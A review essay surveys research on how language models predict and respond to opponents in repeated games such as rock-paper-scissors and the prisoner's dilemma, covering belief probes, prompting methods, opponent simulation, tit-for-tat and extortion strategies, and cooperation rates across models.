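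Opponents that act on predictions of the player's moves make a better test. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* used rock-paper-scissors bots that reasoned at three depths. In outline, a depth-0 bot ignores the player's choices. A depth-1 bot predicts the player's next move from earlier ones and plays to beat it. A depth-2 bot assumes the player is predicting its moves in the same way, so if it has mostly played rock, it expects paper and plays scissors. To win, a player has to reason one step deeper than the bot.

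GPT-5 scored higher than both people and DeepSeek's chat model at every depth, and only its scores rose as the bots became more sophisticated. With each extra step of depth, its average score rose by about 0.06 points a round, while people's fell by about 0.03 and DeepSeek's by 0.23. DeepSeek's scores fell by only 0.12 per step when it was prompted to predict the bot's move before choosing its own, but its overall average did not improve significantly.

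These results are consistent with GPT-5 reasoning about the bots' expectations, but they have other possible explanations. Even a depth-2 bot's moves depend only on the history of the game, so a player who is good at finding patterns could learn to predict them without considering what the bot expects. Such a player may have found the deeper bots' moves more regular. GPT-5 also saw a list of the last ten rounds and had no time limit, while people had no list and only three seconds to choose, so we can infer little about how either reasoned by comparing their results.

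The researchers also fitted models of reasoning to the players' choices. The model that best predicted GPT-5's choices includes several steps of reasoning about the opponent. They then estimated how often each GPT-5 player reasoned at the right depth, but this estimate barely correlated with the player's score (0.12, not statistically significant). They acknowledge that choices alone cannot reveal the mechanism that produced them.

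Their other game gives a further reason for caution. An employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect, and the models played the employee for 150 rounds. When the prompt asked Gemini 2.0 Flash to predict the employer's choice first, its average payoff rose from 14.2 to 22.4 cents a round, even though its predictions were less accurate than a coin flip. The prompt must have helped in some other way, perhaps by making the model vary its choices more.

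A more informative experiment would change what the opponent knows before the opponent makes any new moves. Suppose a model has learned to beat an adaptive bot, then finds out that the bot can no longer see the model's moves. A model that keeps track of what the bot knows should change its forecast of the bot's moves immediately, while one that only extends the earlier pattern would have to wait for the bot's behaviour to change.

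## From predicting a move to choosing the best reply

A player who has spotted a pattern in an opponent's moves hasn't yet gained anything from it. To win points, the player has to:

1. read the history correctly
2. predict the opponent's next move, or the probability of each move
3. work out which reply earns the most against that prediction
4. play that reply

A low score doesn't show which step went wrong. Suppose the opponent is the counter-last bot and the player has just played rock, so the bot will play paper next. The best reply is scissors, but very different mistakes can lead the player to choose rock and lose:

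| Mistake | Move the player expects | Reply the player works out | Move played |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreads its own last move as paper | Scissors | Rock | Rock |
| Thinks the bot plays the move that the player's last move beats | Scissors | Rock | Rock |
| Thinks that rock beats paper | Paper | Rock | Rock |
| Works out the best reply but doesn't play it | Paper | Scissors | Rock |

Mistakes can also cancel out. A player who wrongly expects rock, and then wrongly replies with scissors, beats the bot's paper.

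### Checking the reply against the prediction

Asking a model for its prediction lets researchers judge its reply separately. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) gives a formal test. The test calculates what each action would earn if the model's prediction were correct, and the model passes if it chose an action with the highest payoff. If the prediction is a set of probabilities, the test uses average payoffs. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who expects rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20% would average −0.1 points with rock, 0.3 with paper and −0.2 with scissors, so only paper passes.

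The test does not check whether the prediction was right, and a player who guesses will sometimes pass. *Instrumenting Failure* (2026) therefore compares each result with the level expected by chance. It tested Qwen and Mistral models in games with hidden information, including two simple forms of poker. The models' actions matched their stated beliefs no more often when those beliefs were more accurate.

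Researchers can also give the model a correct prediction, so that it only has to choose the reply. In *Beyond Successful Play* (2026), GPT-5.4 chose the best action in 66.7% of the decisions examined, but in 96.3% when it was given a correct belief about the opponent. The correct belief removed almost 90% of the errors, so GPT-5.4's main difficulty in these decisions was making the prediction.

### Reading beliefs from internal activity

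A model may have information about its opponent that it doesn't report when asked. To look for it, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, examined the internal activity of three open models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. The models played three kinds of game:

- repeated games with two actions and random payoffs, against an opponent who chose each action with a fixed probability
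- a three-player form of poker with 20 cards
- The Chameleon, a party game in which everyone but one player knows a secret word, and the others try to find out who that player is

While a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. The researchers recorded these numbers just before the model chose its action. They trained a probe, a simple linear formula that uses the numbers to estimate a hidden fact such as the opponent's probabilities. They call this estimate the model's internal belief and compared it with the answer the model gave when asked directly.

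The internal beliefs were more accurate than the models' answers in four of five tasks. The exception was the secret word in The Chameleon, for which the researchers could not train the same kind of probe.

The probe could be computing the answers itself from moves that the model has merely stored. To check this for Llama, the researchers trained a similar formula on the visible record of the game. It estimated the opponent's action probabilities almost as well as the probe did, because counting moves is enough for that task. But it did no better than chance at finding a game's equilibrium or telling which of two types the opponent was, while the probe did clearly better. For those tasks, Llama must have combined the information in some way.

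Even the internal beliefs were often wrong. Sobotka and colleagues call this the observation-belief gap, and it grew when the models had to combine several steps. In the easiest version of the opponent-type task, the prompt gave the probability that each type would choose each action. One type might choose action A 28% of the time and the other 63%. The probes identified the type in more than 75% of games for the larger models. Accuracy fell below 65% when each type used different probabilities in "red" and "blue" rounds. When the prompt gave only each type's payoffs, so the model first had to work out the equilibrium, accuracy was sometimes close to the 50% expected by chance.

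The internal beliefs also responded less to new evidence as a game went on. In the example above, seeing the opponent choose A should multiply the odds in favour of the second type by 0.63 / 0.28 = 2.25, whether it happens in round 2 or round 12. Llama's internal beliefs shifted by about the right amount early on but by too little later. By round 10 of the repeated games, the correlation between the actual and correct shifts had fallen to less than half its initial value.

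### The gap between belief and action

Sobotka and colleagues then tested whether the internal beliefs affected the models' choices. They used steering, which adds numbers to a model's internal activity to push the probe's estimate in a chosen direction, for example towards an opponent who mostly plays B. They compared the steered model's choices with its choices when the opponent actually played that way.

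In the repeated games, steering brought the choices closer to that target in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance. For gpt-oss 20B in poker, steering had almost no effect. These results could mean either that the models hold accurate beliefs but make little use of them, or that their choices depend on other internal information that the probe does not capture.

The models' payoffs are better evidence of what the researchers call the belief-action gap, because they can be measured without changing the model's internal activity. In about 95% of the repeated games, always playing the best response to the internal belief would have earned more than the model's own choices. The comparison uses the probability that the model gave to each action, so even a small probability of choosing the worse one counts as a loss. A model could therefore earn less in most games while usually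 choosing the better action.

Some of the loss came from a preference for the letter A. Llama often gave action A a probability above 90% when it was the best response to the internal belief, but when B was the best response, B's probability was usually much lower and varied widely. The first version of the paper called this a first-item bias, because the prompt also listed A first. In a later test that listed B first, the preference stayed with the letter A, so the revised version calls it an action-letter bias. In rock-paper-scissors, a similar preference for the name of a move could prevent a model from exploiting an opponent it had predicted correctly.

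Writing the internal belief into the prompt reduced the letter bias and changed the models' choices considerably, but it did not consistently raise their payoffs.

The prompt told these models to answer with a single letter, so the results may not apply to models that reason in writing first. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reasoned this way and mostly avoided the letter bias, while GPT-5.4 mini answered without written reasoning and leaned towards B. GPT-5.4 mini still used its own stated predictions well when there were two actions, since the best response to them would have earned more in only 8.5% of games. That share rose to 28.1% with three actions, as in rock-paper-scissors.

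### Following a decision through written reasoning

When a model does reason in writing, researchers can see where its prediction and its choice change. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) examined these changes in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a small open model. The model played 250 matches of the prisoner's dilemma, 50 against each of five opponents. Each match lasted 30 rounds, and the model saw the ten most recent rounds before each choice. One opponent always cooperated, one always defected, one chose at random and one played tit-for-tat. The fifth, grim trigger, cooperated until the model defected once, then defected for the rest of the match.

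The researchers cut off the model's reasoning after each sentence and used two multiple-choice questions to ask which type of opponent it was facing and whether it would cooperate or defect. The table compares its answers before it began reasoning with those after it finished.

| Opponent | Identified correctly, before | Identified correctly, after | Probability of best action, before | Probability of best action, after |
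|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 2% | 88% | 27% | 83% |
| Always defects | 91% | 96% | 34% | 94% |
| Random | 0% | 26% | 32% | 87% |
| Grim trigger | 10% | 21% | 41% | 88% |
| Tit-for-tat | 49% | 51% | 71% | 35% |

Reasoning improved the model's choices against every opponent except tit-for-tat. The model rarely identified the random player or grim trigger, but it still usually favoured the best action. Defection is the best reply to any opponent whose moves don't depend on the model's, and to grim trigger once the model has defected, so the model could choose well without knowing which of these opponents it faced.

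Against tit-for-tat the best reply is to cooperate, but reasoning halved the probability that the model would cooperate. In 94.6% of the rounds where the model ended up with the wrong answer about a tit-for-tat opponent, it had reached the right one earlier in its reasoning. In round 10 of one match, for example, it correctly concluded that its opponent was playing tit-for-tat, then noticed one of its own earlier defections in the record and changed its mind. Its probability of defecting then began to rise.

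Some of these errors were unavoidable. If both players defected in all ten rounds the model can see, tit-for-tat and an opponent who always defects have the same record. To tell them apart, the model would have to cooperate and see whether the opponent cooperates in the next round.

As the model reasoned, its answer about the opponent's type tended to change before its chosen action did. It typically settled on a type 29% of the way through its reasoning against the opponent who always defected, and 88% of the way through against tit-for-tat. It settled on an action near the end, at 98%. This order doesn't prove that the belief caused the action. But deleting individual sentences from the reasoning changed the model's predictions of later text, so at least some of the written reasoning affected what followed.

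The text doesn't contain everything that might have influenced the choice. A tool called the Jacobian lens translates the model's internal activity into words it may be about to produce. In one round against tit-for-tat, the word "exploit" appeared in the lens's output 605 tokens before the model wrote it.

### Asking for a prediction first

A simple way to connect the prediction to the reply is to ask the model to predict the other player's move before choosing its own. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, tried this with GPT-4 in the Battle of the Sexes, where two players prefer different options but get nothing unless they choose the same one. When its partner alternated between the options, GPT-4 kept choosing the one it preferred. It coordinated better when asked to predict the partner's move first.

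Riemer and colleagues use a similar prompt with two questions. They first ask the model what the other player will do, then repeat its prediction and ask for the best choice given that prediction. They also score the predictions separately from the payoffs, which is useful because a predict-first prompt can raise payoffs for some other reason, as it did for Gemini 2.0 Flash in the inspection game.

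### Scoring hypotheses and revising the strategy

A more elaborate approach is to keep several possible explanations of the opponent's behaviour and test them as the match goes on. Liu, Zhang and Wen (2026), in *Solving Repeated Games with Large Language Model*, started from an existing system of this kind called Hypothetical Mind. A language model, in this case GPT-4o, proposes hypotheses such as "the opponent counters my last move" and uses each to predict the next move. Each hypothesis has a value *V*, which the system updates after every round:

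*V* ← *V* + 0.3 × (*r* − *V*)

Here *r* is 1 if the prediction was right and −1 if it was wrong. The system relies on a hypothesis once *V* reaches 0.7. If *V* starts at zero, that takes four correct predictions in a row. One wrong prediction always drops *V* below 0.7, since even a hypothesis with the maximum value of 1 falls to 1 + 0.3 × (−2) = 0.4. Two correct predictions then bring it back above 0.7. The method is therefore better suited to bots that always follow their rule than to bots that sometimes depart from it.

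Liu, Zhang and Wen report that in rock-paper-scissors this system often predicted the opponent's move correctly but failed to adjust its play. Their version, Reflective Hypothetical Mind, adds a review after each round. It calculates regret, which is how much more the player would have earned with the best reply to the opponent's actual move. It then scores possible strategies by their expected payoff against the predicted moves, with a penalty for regret, and replaces the current strategy if results are not improving.

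Both systems and plain prompting played 20-round matches against five rock-paper-scissors bots. Three bots each repeated a single move, one cycled through rock, paper and scissors, and one copied the player's last move. The new version earned the most on average, while plain prompting earned moderate rewards and often failed to exploit even a bot that never changed its move. Hypothetical Mind did about as well as the new version against the three constant bots, so the added steps helped mainly against the other two.

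These rewards are only indirect evidence that the new version made better use of its predictions. A player who cycles through rock, paper and scissors out of habit will beat the copying bot in every round after the first, and can by chance beat the cycling bot too. Comparing each reply with the prediction behind it would test this more directly. There were also only five matches against each bot.

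In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, the new version did best against three of six opponents, including tit-for-tat. Plain GPT-4o did best against grim trigger and two language-model opponents, one prompted to be cooperative and the other to behave like a person.

The regret formula can't explain the success against tit-for-tat, because it treats the opponent's move as fixed, so defecting never causes regret and cooperating always does. If the new version learned to cooperate, GPT-4o must have considered the effect on later rounds elsewhere in its reasoning.

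### Testing replies on a simulated opponent

*Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) bases its method on fictitious play, a procedure from 1951. In each round, the player counts how often the opponent has made each move, treats those frequencies as probabilities and plays the best response. Smooth fictitious play adds a random amount to each move's estimated payoff before choosing the move with the highest total, which makes the player harder to predict.

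If the random amounts shrink at a suitable rate, the player's average payoff will eventually be at least about what the best fixed mix of moves would have earned, whatever the opponent does. In rock-paper-scissors, every fixed mix averages zero against ROTATEBOT's cycle, so a player could meet this guarantee without ever exploiting the cycle.

Liu, Wang and colleagues adapted the procedure to negotiation, where counting doesn't work because players rarely write exactly the same message twice. Before each message, their method does the following:

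1. An auxiliary language model reads the earlier negotiations, summarizes how the opponent behaves and then plays the opponent's part.
2. The main model drafts five messages, each based on a different strategy.
3. The two models play out the rest of the negotiation from each draft.
4. The main model sends the draft that led to the highest simulated reward.

The researchers prove that errors in the simulated opponent reduce the best plan's reward by at most an amount proportional to the total size of those errors. This doesn't guarantee a good result in practice, because the five drafts may not include the best plan.

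They tested the method in two games. In one, a seller whose costs are 43 and a buyer with a budget of 63 bargain over a price. In the other, two players trade resources that they value differently. The main opponent was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which also saw the earlier negotiations and could adapt. Seeing the history was not enough for a model to improve. When two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash bargained 20 times, their rewards mostly stayed flat.

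The table shows average gains over plain prompting in the bargaining game, on the paper's reward scale. In the middle column, a single model simulated both sides of the negotiation in one long answer.

| Model and role | Thinking mode | Simulation in one answer | Separate simulated opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, buyer | 2.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, seller | −1.5 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
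| Qwen3, buyer | −0.4 | 2.6 | 10.0 |
| Qwen3, seller | 11.2 | 11.1 | 18.5 |
| Llama 3.3, buyer | No such mode | 0.3 | 4.8 |
| Llama 3.3, seller | No such mode | 5.3 | 14.7 |

The averages come from ten runs, and those in the last column have margins of error from about 1.5 to 3.1. The method's small advantage over the other methods for Claude could therefore be luck, but the gains over plain prompting for Qwen3 and Llama 3.3 are too large to be luck. When Gemini used the method against Claude, Qwen and Llama models, it gained between 4.1 and 6.9.

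Part of the benefit came from having several drafts to choose from. In another version, a model picked the most promising draft without simulating the opponent. Qwen3 gained 18.1 this way as the seller, almost as much as with the full method. As the buyer, it gained only 4.1, compared with 10.0 when it simulated the opponent.

The simulations use many tokens. With four drafts instead of five, Gemini used about 11 times as many as with plain prompting. A rock-paper-scissors player would not need drafts or long simulations, because it can calculate each move's expected payoff directly from its prediction. The negotiation results therefore don't show how much the method would help against a simple bot, where the harder part is often finding the bot's rule.

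## Tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who can predict the opponent's next move knows what to play. Tit-for-tat is easy to predict because it repeats the player's previous move. But defection always earns the most against the predicted move, and a player who defects every round does badly. To do well, the player has to choose moves based on the whole strategy, including how it will react later.

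### The best reply to tit-for-tat

The table shows what four plans earn over 16 rounds against true tit-for-tat. The payoffs are the same as before: 4 each for mutual cooperation, 6 for lone defection, 2 each for mutual defection and 1 for lone cooperation.

| Player's plan | Player's total | Tit-for-tat's total |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, then defect in the last round | 66 | 61 |
| Always cooperate | 64 | 64 |
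| Alternate, starting with defection | 56 | 56 |
| Always defect | 36 | 31 |

Defecting once against tit-for-tat earns a player 2 extra points in that round. Tit-for-tat then defects in the next round, so a player who goes back to cooperating gets 1 point instead of 4, for a net loss of 1 point. Continuing to defect increases the loss, because each further round of mutual defection yields 2 points instead of 4. Defection raises a player's total only in the last round, when tit-for-tat can no longer respond. The highest possible score against tit-for-tat is therefore 66 points.

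The player beats tit-for-tat by 5 points with both the best and the worst of these plans. The player takes a 5-point lead by defecting while tit-for-tat cooperates, and loses it the next time the player cooperates, because tit-for-tat is then defecting. The last round alone therefore decides the final margin, which is 5 points if the player defects and zero if the player cooperates. Exploiting tit-for-tat means earning as many points as possible from its rule, which the margin does not measure.

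If both players know that round 16 is the last, the only equilibrium outcome is mutual defection in every round. The argument for this is called backward induction. Both players should defect in round 16, so nothing they do in round 15 can affect it, so they should defect in round 15 as well, and so on back to round 1. The argument depends on the opponent reasoning the same way. Tit-for-tat doesn't, so a player who always defects against it earns 36 points instead of 66.

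### When nobody knows which round is last

Now suppose that after each round the match continues with probability δ. Tit-for-tat's next move depends only on the player's last one, so the player is only ever in one of two situations, with tit-for-tat about to cooperate or about to defect. A best plan can make the same choice each time a situation comes up. That leaves three plans to compare, with these expected totals:

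- always cooperate: 4 / (1 − δ)
- alternate, starting with defection: (6 + δ) / (1 − δ²)
- always defect: 6 + 2δ / (1 − δ)

Cooperating does at least as well as alternating if 4(1 + δ) ≥ 6 + δ, which means δ ≥ 2/3. It does at least as well as always defecting if δ ≥ 1/2. Cooperating is therefore a best response if the continuation probability δ is at least 2/3, which means that matches last at least three rounds on average. The player does best by alternating if δ is between 1/4 and 2/3, and by always defecting if δ is below 1/4.

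Most of the experiments below use payoffs of 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 5 for defecting against a cooperator, and 0 for cooperating against a defector. These payoffs give the same thresholds.

### Too many equilibria

In rock-paper-scissors, every equilibrium gives each player an average of zero, so equilibrium play is a definite standard. The prisoner's dilemma with an uncertain end has infinitely many equilibria, and their payoffs differ. Folk theorems show that if each round is likely enough to be followed by another, equilibrium play can give almost any pair of average payoffs that the game can produce, as long as each player gets more than they could guarantee alone. Here a player can guarantee 2 points a round by always defecting.

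The players can sustain such a pair by following a pattern that produces it and answering any departure by defecting for the rest of the match. The pattern need not be fair. If the first player defects in every fourth round and the second always cooperates, the first averages 4.5 points and the second 3.25. The second player still has reason to go along, because departing from the pattern would bring permanent defection and an average of about 2.

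The two simplest equilibria are for both players to use tit-for-tat, which is an equilibrium when δ is at least 2/3, and for both always to defect, which is an equilibrium at any δ. The first yields 4 points a round and the second yields 2. A test that checked only whether two models were playing an equilibrium would pass a pair playing either one.

Choosing between these equilibria means guessing which one the opponent is playing, and one wrong guess loses far more points than the other. Over 16 rounds, playing tit-for-tat against an opponent who always defects scores 31 points instead of 32, while always defecting against tit-for-tat scores 36 instead of 66. A player can find out which opponent they face by cooperating in the first round, which loses only one point if the opponent always defects.

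Game theorists also use a stricter standard, subgame perfection, which requires each player's strategy to be a best response after every possible history, including histories that only a mistake would produce. Mutual tit-for-tat fails this standard. Suppose one player defects by accident while the other cooperates. If both stick to tit-for-tat, they will take turns defecting from then on. The player who is due to retaliate would get 6, 1, 6, 1 and so on by retaliating, but 4 every round by forgiving. From the comparison above, retaliating is best only if δ is at most 2/3, while cooperating in the first place requires δ to be at least 2/3.

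Even when δ is exactly 2/3, mutual tit-for-tat fails after another history, in which both players have just defected. Under tit-for-tat, they keep defecting and get 2 points a round. A player who cooperates once instead gets 1, 6, 1, 6 and so on, which is better whenever δ is above 1/4. With these payoffs, mutual tit-for-tat is therefore never subgame perfect, even when it is an equilibrium. Mutual defection, the equilibrium with the lowest payoff, is always subgame perfect. So is mutual grim trigger when δ is at least 1/2, if a defection by either player sets off the punishment.

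A player who expects a long match against a tit-for-tat bot should still cooperate, because the bot will retaliate against defection whether or not retaliating raises its own payoff.

### Extortion

In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, William Press and Freeman Dyson (2012) found a family of strategies that fix the relation between the two players' scores. Some of these, called extortionate strategies, guarantee that one player's surplus (average points above the mutual-defection payoff) is a chosen multiple of the other's.

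The extortionate strategy below works with the payoffs 4, 1, 6 and 2 and takes twice the opponent's surplus. The third column shows the extortioner's new chance of cooperating minus its last move, with cooperation as 1 and defection as 0.

| Last round | Extortioner's chance of cooperating next | Change | Extortioner's surplus minus twice the opponent's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 80% | −0.2 | 2 − 4 = −2 |
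| Only the extortioner cooperated | 10% | −0.9 | −1 − 8 = −9 |
| Only the opponent cooperated | 60% | +0.6 | 4 + 2 = 6 |
| Both defected | 0% | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |

Each number in the last column is ten times the change next to it. Over a long match, the changes must average zero, because the extortioner's rate of cooperation can't rise or fall forever. So the last column must average zero too, which makes the extortioner's surplus twice the opponent's, however the opponent plays.

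The opponent's best response is to cooperate every time. The extortioner then cooperates in three quarters of rounds and averages 4.5 to the opponent's 3.25, the same as in the unfair pattern above. If the opponent always defects instead, both players average 2. Two extortioners playing each other also end up with 2 each, because each can have twice the other's surplus only if both surpluses are zero.

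Tit-for-tat belongs to the same family, with a multiple of 1. It forces the two players' averages to be equal in a long match, so nobody can beat it by more than 5 points. A player facing an extortioner may fall far behind even when playing the best possible reply.

Press and Dyson also proved that a longer memory gives no advantage against an opponent who responds only to the last round. A player who uses the whole history still cooperates at some average rate after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. A second player who looks only at the last round and cooperates at those same four rates will get the same long-run score, because the opponent never reacts to anything further back.

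The theorem assumes that the player already knows the opponent's strategy. Against a known tit-for-tat opponent, the player needs only the last round to choose a reply. A player who doesn't yet know whether the opponent uses tit-for-tat or grim trigger can learn a lot from earlier rounds.

In some games, a player doesn't need even that much memory. *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games* (Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi, 2026) studies games in which changing your action has the same effect on your own payoff whatever your opponent does. When such a game is repeated endlessly, a player can always do best against an opponent who reacts only to the player's last move by repeating a single action. The game with payoffs 4, 1, 6 and 2 isn't of this type, because defecting gains 2 points against a cooperator but 1 against a defector.

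Lesigang and colleagues also sort the equilibria by the actions a strategy uses against a copy of itself. With two actions, there are three classes: strategies that end up cooperating with their copy, strategies that end up defecting, and strategies that use both actions and give every opponent the same average payoff.

### GPT-4's grudge

*Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* reported one of the first experiments with language models in the prisoner's dilemma. The 2023 version covered GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the version published in 2025 added Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B. Matches lasted ten rounds, a number given in the prompt. Each player received 8 if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector received 10 and the other player received nothing.

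GPT-4 played against a bot that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round, then defected for the rest of the match. The researchers describe this as unforgiving, but it was the right reply after the first round, because this bot never retaliates. GPT-4 earned 90 points and would have earned 72 by cooperating throughout. Refusing to forgive a defection would lose many points against tit-for-tat, which was not among the bots.

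GPT-4 also cooperated in all ten rounds with a bot that always cooperated, earning 80 points when defecting would have earned 100. Both results are consistent with grim trigger. Changes to the prompt could alter its play. It defected throughout when the researchers described the bot's plan in advance, and it began to forgive when they mentioned that the other player might make mistakes. However, the published version of *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* reports that GPT-4 didn't adjust in the last round or when the chance of the game continuing changed.

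### Tournaments with tit-for-tat in the field

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) put models into tournaments with ten classic strategies, including tit-for-tat, a generous version that forgives 10% of defections, and a suspicious version that opens with defection. Each tournament had five phases, and strategies that scored above average gained copies in the next phase. The prompt stated the probability that the match would end after each round and instructed the model to maximize its score.

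These chances fall on both sides of the threshold for cooperating with tit-for-tat:

| Chance of ending after each round | Best reply to tit-for-tat | GPT-4o mini cooperates | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Cooperate | 88% | 85% |
| 25% | Cooperate | 87% | 77% |
| 75% | Open with defection | 96% | 2% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash adjusted in the right direction and GPT-4o mini did not. In the 75% tournament, Gemini grew from two copies to 16 of the 24 players, suspicious tit-for-tat took the other 8 places, and GPT-4o mini had disappeared by the third phase. But the two models' average scores were close, at 2.21 and 2.17 points a move. The rule for copying strategies magnified small differences, and each tournament ran only once, so the final copy counts are weaker evidence than the cooperation rates.

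The models also wrote a short explanation before each move. In a sample from the 25% tournament, Gemini cooperated in 63% of moves when its explanation mentioned how long the match might last and in 82% when it did not. Payne and Alloui-Cros take such differences as evidence that the reasoning affects the move. If so, the reasoning did not always improve the move, since cooperation is still the best reply to tit-for-tat at 25%.

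Forgiveness depended on which opponents were in the field. In games with a 10% chance of ending after each round, GPT-4o mini cooperated after 16% of the rounds in which only its opponent had defected, something tit-for-tat never does. That rose to 47% when the field consisted of three language models, a random player and one classic strategy. In that field, Claude 3 Haiku forgave 63% of the time and Gemini 9%.

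In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025) matched models with a larger field of 240 classical strategies, in games that either lasted 50 rounds or had a 5% chance of ending after each round. They report that the models did at least as well as the best classical strategies, but they do not name the models. They also count wins, which is misleading here because tit-for-tat can never outscore its opponent, while no opponent can outscore a player who always defects.

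In a second experiment, the opponent switched strategies partway through. According to the abstract and the results section, the models adapted about as fast as people or faster, but according to the introduction they adapted more slowly. In the results table, the models took 3.7 rounds to adjust and people took 5.4, but only ten people took part. Some payoffs in the same table look impossible. A player who cooperates in 81.4% of rounds can average at most 0.814 × 3 + 0.186 × 5 ≈ 3.4 points, but the table gives 4.25.

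The measure of adaptation is also doubtful. Singh and colleagues counted the rounds a player took to recover after the opponent switched strategies, and in describing their results they treat a return to cooperation as recovery. But if the opponent has switched to constant defection, a player who has adapted should stop cooperating.

### Do models' strategies form equilibria?

In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) described each possible outcome of the previous round to a model and asked for its next move, 50 times per outcome. A match would have shown only the model's responses to outcomes that came up in play. The actions had the neutral names L and R, and the model had to answer with one letter and no explanation. The researchers could use the answers to work out how each model's strategy would do against any opponent.

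All five models always cooperated after mutual cooperation. They differed in how they responded to defection:

| Player | Cooperates after only the opponent defected | Cooperates after only the player defected | Cooperates after both defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Never | Always | Always |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Never | 2% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | Never | Never | Never |
| GPT-5 | Never | 54% | Always or nearly always |
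| Llama 3.3 70B | 26% | 98% | 56% |
| Tit-for-tat | Never | Always | Never |

Claude, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama always opened with cooperation, so they would cooperate with tit-for-tat throughout. Gemini opened with defection in 9 of 50 trials, and at the rates in the table it could never return to mutual cooperation with tit-for-tat after doing so. It would have to cooperate once while tit-for-tat was still defecting and then cooperate again, but Gemini never cooperated after a round in which it had cooperated and its opponent had defected. It would then average about 1.7 points a round instead of 3.

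Pal and colleagues tested whether each strategy was an equilibrium by checking that no opponent could earn more against it than it earns against a copy of itself. All five strategies passed the test in an endless game. When the game had a 1% chance of ending after each round, only the strategies of GPT-4o and Llama passed.

The failure can be small, as it is for Claude's strategy, which retaliates for one round and then cooperates again. An opponent who always defects gets 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on, which averages 3, the same as mutual cooperation, but the opponent collects the 5 first. With a 1% chance of ending after each round, a match lasts 100 rounds on average, and the defector can expect about 301 points instead of 300. A pass-or-fail test does not distinguish this one-point gain from a serious weakness.

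The researchers then stated the chance of the game ending in the prompt and varied it from 1% to 50%. Gemini and GPT-5 cooperated less as the chance rose, as theory recommends, but their strategies were never equilibria. Llama ignored the change and used grim trigger at every setting, yet its strategy was an equilibrium each time.

In a separate set of matches, the five models played one another and themselves for ten rounds. When the prompt gave the exact number of rounds, GPT-5 cooperated nine times and then defected, which is also the best reply to tit-for-tat. The other four cooperated to the end, even though defecting in the last round earns more whatever the opponent does.

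### Reciprocity and the last round

Affonso measured how often each of 25 models cooperated after its opponent cooperated and after its opponent defected. The figures combine the prisoner's dilemma with other games of cooperation, most of which lasted ten rounds.

| Model | After cooperation | After defection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% |
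| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |
| Tit-for-tat | 100% | 0% |

Affonso compares Claude Opus 4.6 to tit-for-tat and the Gemini 3 models to grim trigger, because the Gemini models almost never cooperated right after a defection. But tit-for-tat never does that either. The two strategies differ in how they respond once the opponent cooperates again, and these two percentages don't separate that case from the others.

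The models differ more clearly in the last round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 87% of first rounds, in more than half of the rounds up to the ninth and in none of the tenth rounds. The best reply to tit-for-tat is to cooperate for nine rounds and then defect. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in almost every first round and in 57% of tenth rounds, compared with 10% to 20% for people in similar experiments. Cooperating with tit-for-tat in the last round earns 2 points less than defecting.

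GPT-5 Nano cooperated in fewer than 3% of rounds at any stage. A player who always defects against tit-for-tat would score 14 points over ten rounds, out of a possible 32. Backward induction leads to defection in every round, but the measurements don't show whether the model reasoned that way or just tended to defect.

### Do newer models cooperate more or less?

The studies disagree. These are some comparisons between older and newer models, the first two from Payne and Alloui-Cros and the others from Affonso:

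| Older and newer model | End of the match | Older cooperates | Newer cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% chance after each round | 63% | 85% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini | 10% chance after each round | 81% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash | Known, usually round 10 | 8% | 57% |
| GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 Mini | Known, usually round 10 | 50% | 6% |

Google's models became more cooperative in both studies. OpenAI's small models became less cooperative in Affonso's study, although the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated in 48% of rounds. Part of that difference may come from the opponents, because GPT-5.4 played only scripted bots while the smaller models also played each other. A model that always copied its opponent's last move would have a low cooperation rate if it often met GPT-5 Nano. The same problem affects the comparison between Anthropic's small Haiku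 models, which cooperated in about 40% of rounds, and its larger models, which cooperated in about 70%.

Other researchers find a different trend or none. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Fontana and colleagues in which Llama 3 cooperated less than Llama 2 over 100 rounds. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) had models write whole strategies that were cooperative, aggressive or neutral, then simulated populations in which successful types spread. With the plain prompt and equal starting shares of each type, the cooperative type took over in 49% of runs for both Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and in 53% for both GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 Mini.

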